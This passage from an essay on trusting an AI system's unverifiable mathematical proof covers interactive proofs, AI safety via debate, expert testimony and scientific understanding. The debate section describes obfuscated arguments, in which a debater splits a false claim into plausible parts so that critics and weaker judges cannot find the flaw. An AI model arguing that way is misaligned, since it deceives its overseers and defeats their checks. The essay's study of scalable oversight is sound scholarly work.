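3. She asks which network it came from.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be confident that the networks differ without knowing how.

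In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every question a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. The verifier needs only a polynomial amount of time. "Polynomial" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

His method turns the claim into a series of claims about polynomials (expressions such as x³ + 2x). A prover who starts with a false claim must keep giving wrong polynomials to support it. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the degree is 10 and the verifier tests one of a million values at random, a wrong polynomial passes with probability at most 10 in a million.

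This guarantee holds even if the prover is trying to deceive her. It requires that the question has a precise formal statement and that the prover can't predict her random choices. An honest prover may also need far more computing power than any real system has. The first requirement is the obstacle for the panel, because the argument is in notation they can't read. If they had a formal version of it, they could check it in Lean instead.

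### Debate before a weaker judge

People can also ask one AI system to criticise another's work. The mathematician who wrote the Information Age article asked ChatGPT about the October results, and it called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". But a reader who can't follow the proof can't easily tell whether the proof or the criticism is wrong.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and criticise each other. A judge who knows less than either system decides which has won. Developers train both systems to win, hoping that defending a false claim is harder than exposing one.

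Suppose the argument given to the panel has 300,000 steps, and a second system, the critic, reports a mistake in it. The first system states exactly what it has established by the halfway point, and the critic has to identify which half contains the mistake. They then divide that half in the same way. After 19 divisions only one step is left, since 2¹⁹ is more than 300,000, and the panel has to judge only that step.

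Irving and his colleagues proved that debate can settle the same wide range of questions as Shamir's interactive proofs, provided that both systems play perfectly and the judge reliably answers the last small question correctly. Neither condition can safely be assumed in the proof case. The last step may be in the unfamiliar notation, and the definitions needed to read it may depend on thousands of earlier pages.

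The critic may also be unable to find the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into many plausible parts and neither side can tell which part is wrong. The critic may be sure that there is a mistake somewhere and still lose. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem when, roughly, tiny changes in the probability of individual steps would not change the conclusion. Long proofs fit that condition poorly, because tiny risks at each step can add up to a large one.

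Experiments have given debate some support. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had human judges answer questions about long stories they had not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The following year Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

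In these experiments the debaters had read something that the judges hadn't. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried tasks, such as mathematics problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. The panel is in this second situation, since it has all 30,000 pages but can't follow them. The models in these experiments were also much weaker than current ones, and a stronger debater may be better at both finding and hiding mistakes.

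Even a perfect check would not show that the system understood anything. The prover in the network example might have tried every relabelling. A system could also generate steps at random and keep those Lean accepted until it happened to reach a complete proof of the conjecture. The panel would still need the tests of understanding described earlier.

### Choosing whom to believe

Suppose now that the panel have no way to verify the answer, and a second AI system tells them that the conjecture is false. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence that she might have:

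- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, such as those who award degrees;
- signs that an expert has an interest in one answer or is biased;
- the experts' past records.

A novice who cannot follow two experts' arguments can sometimes still see that one answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of expertise but warns that a smooth speaker may only seem to be the better expert. This warning applies strongly to language models, which are fluent on almost any subject.

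Agreement between systems is weaker evidence if the systems aren't independent. Suppose that a conjecture is as likely to be true as false, and that each system is right about such questions 90% of the time. If one system says the conjecture is true, the probability that it is true rises to 90%. If a second, independent system agrees, the probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. But if the second system is a copy that always gives the same answer, the probability stays at 90%. If the two systems were trained on much the same text, the probability will be somewhere in between.

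An expert's involvement can also be mistaken for endorsement. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. The group examining it included two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they stressed in an open letter that taking part did not mean certifying the result. The day before, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies not to choose who sees their results first, partly because the companies would be using those people's reputations.

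Goldman thinks an expert's track record is often a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. A novice can't predict the next eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day an astronomer names. The panel's forty short proofs are a record of this kind, and so are answers the panel writes down now and checks later. Goldman doesn't promise that a novice will always have enough evidence to choose between experts, and the panel may not have enough on a question as unusual as the forty-first.

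### Relying on a process nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek, who defined opacity in terms of surveying, think that people can be justified in relying on an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They call this view computational reliabilism. It develops Goldman's earlier theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, they list four sources of evidence for reliability. For a climate simulation, these might work as follows:

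- Verification and validation: scientists test the program on equations with known solutions and compare its results with past temperatures.
- Robustness analysis: they make small changes to the assumptions and see whether the results stay roughly the same.
- Past successes and failures: they look at how earlier forecasts turned out.
- Expert knowledge: they ask climatologists whether the model makes sense.

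These sources have to be reliable themselves, but scientists do not need to follow the calculation.

This is a sensible account of how scientists use simulations, but it doesn't specify which results the panel should count. The system's perfect record covers only short proofs, not 30,000-page arguments. A good record can also hide a weakness, as KataGo's did. Koskinen describes a small, colourful patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image-recognition programs report a toaster whatever else was in the picture.

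### Trust and responsibility

Koskinen thinks that reliability is not enough for science, because scientists need to trust one another. Trust, in her sense, is more than reliance. Someone who relies on a rope can only be disappointed if it breaks, while someone who trusts a colleague can be betrayed. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they don't have the expertise to check.
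2. This is acceptable only if they have good reason to trust those colleagues, who can be held responsible for what they do.
3. Nobody can hold an instrument responsible, so scientists who depend on one need to trust somebody who understands it and answers for it.
4. Nobody fully understands how the most powerful AI systems reach their results.
5. So nobody can answer for these systems in the way that scientific trust requires.

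Koskinen concludes that the leading account of trust in science can't explain why it is acceptable for scientists to use AI, though she doesn't conclude that they should stop. She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together count as one responsible agent. Palermos and Pritchard would allow this only if the scientist could monitor how the system worked, which is impossible if the system is opaque. Andy Clark does not require monitoring, but on his view the scientist would be answering for a process she knows little about.

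Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects to the move from step 4 to step 5. He thinks people can take responsibility for something they do not fully understand, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. A father does not know everything that goes on in his three-year-old's brain, but he is responsible if the child damages a neighbour's property. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either. Koskinen herself says they cannot be aware of all their background assumptions, so if step 5 followed from step 4, no researcher could take responsibility for their own work.

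The example of the child is not much help to Peters. The father may have to pay for a broken window, but this gives the neighbours no reason to believe what his son tells them. The example of the researcher is much better and seems to show that Koskinen asks for too much. Peters suggests that science relies on peer review, replication and training because minds are opaque, and that developers and independent auditors can apply similar controls to AI systems.

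Peters's own condition still requires that someone can make the system reliable. For short proofs in number theory, the developers can probably show this. For the 30,000 pages, no one has a way to find out how often such arguments are right. Peters accepts that existing controls on AI may be weaker than those on researchers. So even if he is right about responsibility, the panel can't solve its problem by finding a company willing to take responsibility for the system.

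### When the system's word could give knowledge

On a knowledge-first account, the panel might come to know that the conjecture is true by trusting the system's answer. Williamson's safety requirement suggests that this is possible only if the conjecture is true, the system could not easily have given a wrong answer to this question, and the panel could not easily have accepted a wrong answer from another source in the same way.

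The panel could learn from the system that the conjecture is true, even if the system has no beliefs and doesn't know this itself, provided its developers had made it reliable enough on questions like this one. Travellers similarly learn train times from a station board, which has no beliefs either.

How the panel chose the system also matters. Suppose the institute bought it without researching it, and most systems on sale are unreliable at number theory. The panel are then like the reader who happened to pick the one good book about the Comanche. Kvanvig would say they don't know the conjecture, and Grimm might say they do. If the panel had tested several systems and kept the best, their trust would depend much less on luck.

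If these conditions hold, the panel know that the conjecture is true without having verified it, though they may be unable to tell that they know it. Their ignorance would then no longer prevent them from knowing that the system knows it too, but they would still need evidence that the system is more like a colleague than a station board.

The panel has only forty short proofs to go on, so it probably can't be confident that the conditions hold. But it can avoid having to decide. The institute could publish results that explicitly assume the conjecture, as mathematicians have long done with theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

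### What the overseers themselves understand

Heidari and Mohseni argue that depending on an AI system differs from depending on a human expert, because when people depend on an expert, somebody in the community still understands the matter and others can question her. If no human understands an AI system's result, the community has a gap in its understanding even if the result is correct. They want the community to be able to explain and challenge its findings, and to keep doing so without a particular AI system.

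By this standard, a Lean check achieves little. Heidari and Mohseni compare it to hearing the result from a reliable source, and they note that even a mathematician who checks a proof line by line may not learn why the theorem holds. They propose four rules for findings that someone has verified but nobody understands:

- Labelling: a paper that reports an AI system's finding says whether any human can explain why it holds.
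- Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and universities give credit for it.
- Priority: researchers first explain the findings that would be costliest if wrong, that many others depend on, or that bear on what research should aim at.

The first rule would be easy to adopt. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to the October results in computer science and related areas, already puts a badge on each result that has a Lean proof. A second badge could mark the results that somebody can explain.

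The rules don't prevent anyone from using a verified finding, even if no one can fully explain it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. Heidari and Mohseni also allow researchers to skip the work of understanding in an emergency if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on this democratically, everyone is told, and explaining the results later is made a priority.

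They admit that explaining old results takes time away from finding new ones. Spending that time seems easier to justify in medicine than in mathematics. A drug that worked in trials may fail in a new kind of patient, and doctors who understand the drug are more likely to predict this. A theorem that Lean has verified won't stop being true, so the reason to explain it is that the explanation may help people prove other things, or that they simply want to understand it.

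According to Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system, such as an instrument or a theory, if she has the skills to use it successfully for her purposes and deserves credit for acquiring them. A radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-ray images has this kind of understanding, even if she can't state her method. Being able to see the images is not enough, because sighted people do nothing to earn that ability.

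Stuart thinks current AI systems lack this kind of understanding, however well they perform, because they are not responsible for their abilities. He takes this from the majority view among philosophers of AI rather than arguing for it. Whether this kind of understanding requires such responsibility is also open to doubt. In one story, lightning creates a man in a swamp who already knows physics. He deserves no praise for his understanding, but people who read the story still credited him with it.

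Stuart is more hopeful about the people who use AI systems. They can gain pragmatic understanding by treating a system as a tool or collaborator, provided their own skills improve. A panel member who learned a technique from page 200 and used it on another problem would have gained some pragmatic understanding. The panel might also become skilled at questioning the system and noticing when it goes wrong. They could come to understand the system very well in this way without seeing why the conjecture holds.

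### Where the panel could end up

The table below assumes that the conjecture is true. A panel that fully understood why it is true could normally check the argument. So in the rows where the panel understands but the output is unverified, the panel sees the main idea but can't check all the details.

| Output verified? | System credited? | Panel understands? | How this could happen | What the panel could do |
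|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Lean accepts the proof, the system does well on tests of understanding, and the panel learn its main idea | Build on the result and teach it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Lean accepts the proof and the system does well on the tests, but nobody can follow it | Build on the result, label it as not understood, and ask the system for simpler explanations |
| Yes | No | Yes | Lean accepts a proof that the system found by blind search, and the panel work out why it succeeds | Build on the result, but expect no insight from the system next time |
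| Yes | No | No | Lean accepts the proof, and there is no good evidence that the system understands it | Build on the result and label it as not understood |
| No | Yes | Yes | The system has correctly answered many questions that mathematicians settled later, and the panel see its main idea | Publish the idea and try to fill in the details |
| No | Yes | No | The system has the same record, but the panel can't follow its argument | Publish theorems that assume the conjecture, and ask for a Lean version |
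| No | No | Yes | The panel find a good idea in the early chapters but have reason to doubt the system | Develop the idea into a proof of their own |
| No | No | No | The panel have only forty short proofs and the 30,000 pages | Ask for a Lean version and test the system further |
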